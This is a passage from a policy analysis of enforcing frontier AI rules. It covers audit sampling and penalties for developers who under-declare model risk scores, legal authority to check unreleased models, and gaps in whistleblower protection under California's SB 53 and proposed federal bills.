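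In the earlier example, where the chance of a challenge was also 20%, the developer of the risky model came forward only if a challenge would cost it more than $800 million. At the FRONTIER Act's usual maximum of $1 million a day, the penalty for a single violation would take 800 days to reach that amount. The checks would therefore need either heavier penalties or a larger sample. Officials could also select more of the models whose declared scores were just below the threshold, as long as every model had some chance of being selected.

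Officials need money, but no new law, to check models already on the market. They need a statute to check unreleased models without the developer's consent. The FRONTIER Act's extra assessments come close to providing that authority, but they apply only to very large developers, and the companies most likely to have left themselves out of the program are smaller.

### Protection for whistleblowers

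An employee may be the only person who both knows that a model was left out of the program and wants others to know. Protecting that employee costs the government little. Companies would have to investigate complaints, some of them mistaken, and would worry about secrets leaking, though a confidential government channel could limit that risk.

Late amendments to California's SB 53 narrowed eligibility for whistleblower protection and weakened safeguards that critics had sought, according to *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025). The law's specific protections cover employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who runs the computing cluster, or an accountant who knows that the revenue figure is wrong, could have the best evidence of under-designation but lack that responsibility.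 California's general whistleblower law may still protect them if they reasonably believe that the company broke the law.

Federal protection for employees who report an omitted model needs a statute, because an agency can't stop a private company from firing someone just by agreeing to take reports. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes employee protections in the Great American AI Act, an earlier discussion draft by Obernolte and Trahan. The FRONTIER Act as introduced has no such section. It would let any member of the public report a safety incident confidentially, but an omitted model isn't an incident, and confidentiality does little to protect an employee if only three people could have known about the omission.

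Whistleblower protection would also do little for the current federal review, because a developer that leaves out a covered model hasn't broken a rule that an employee could report.
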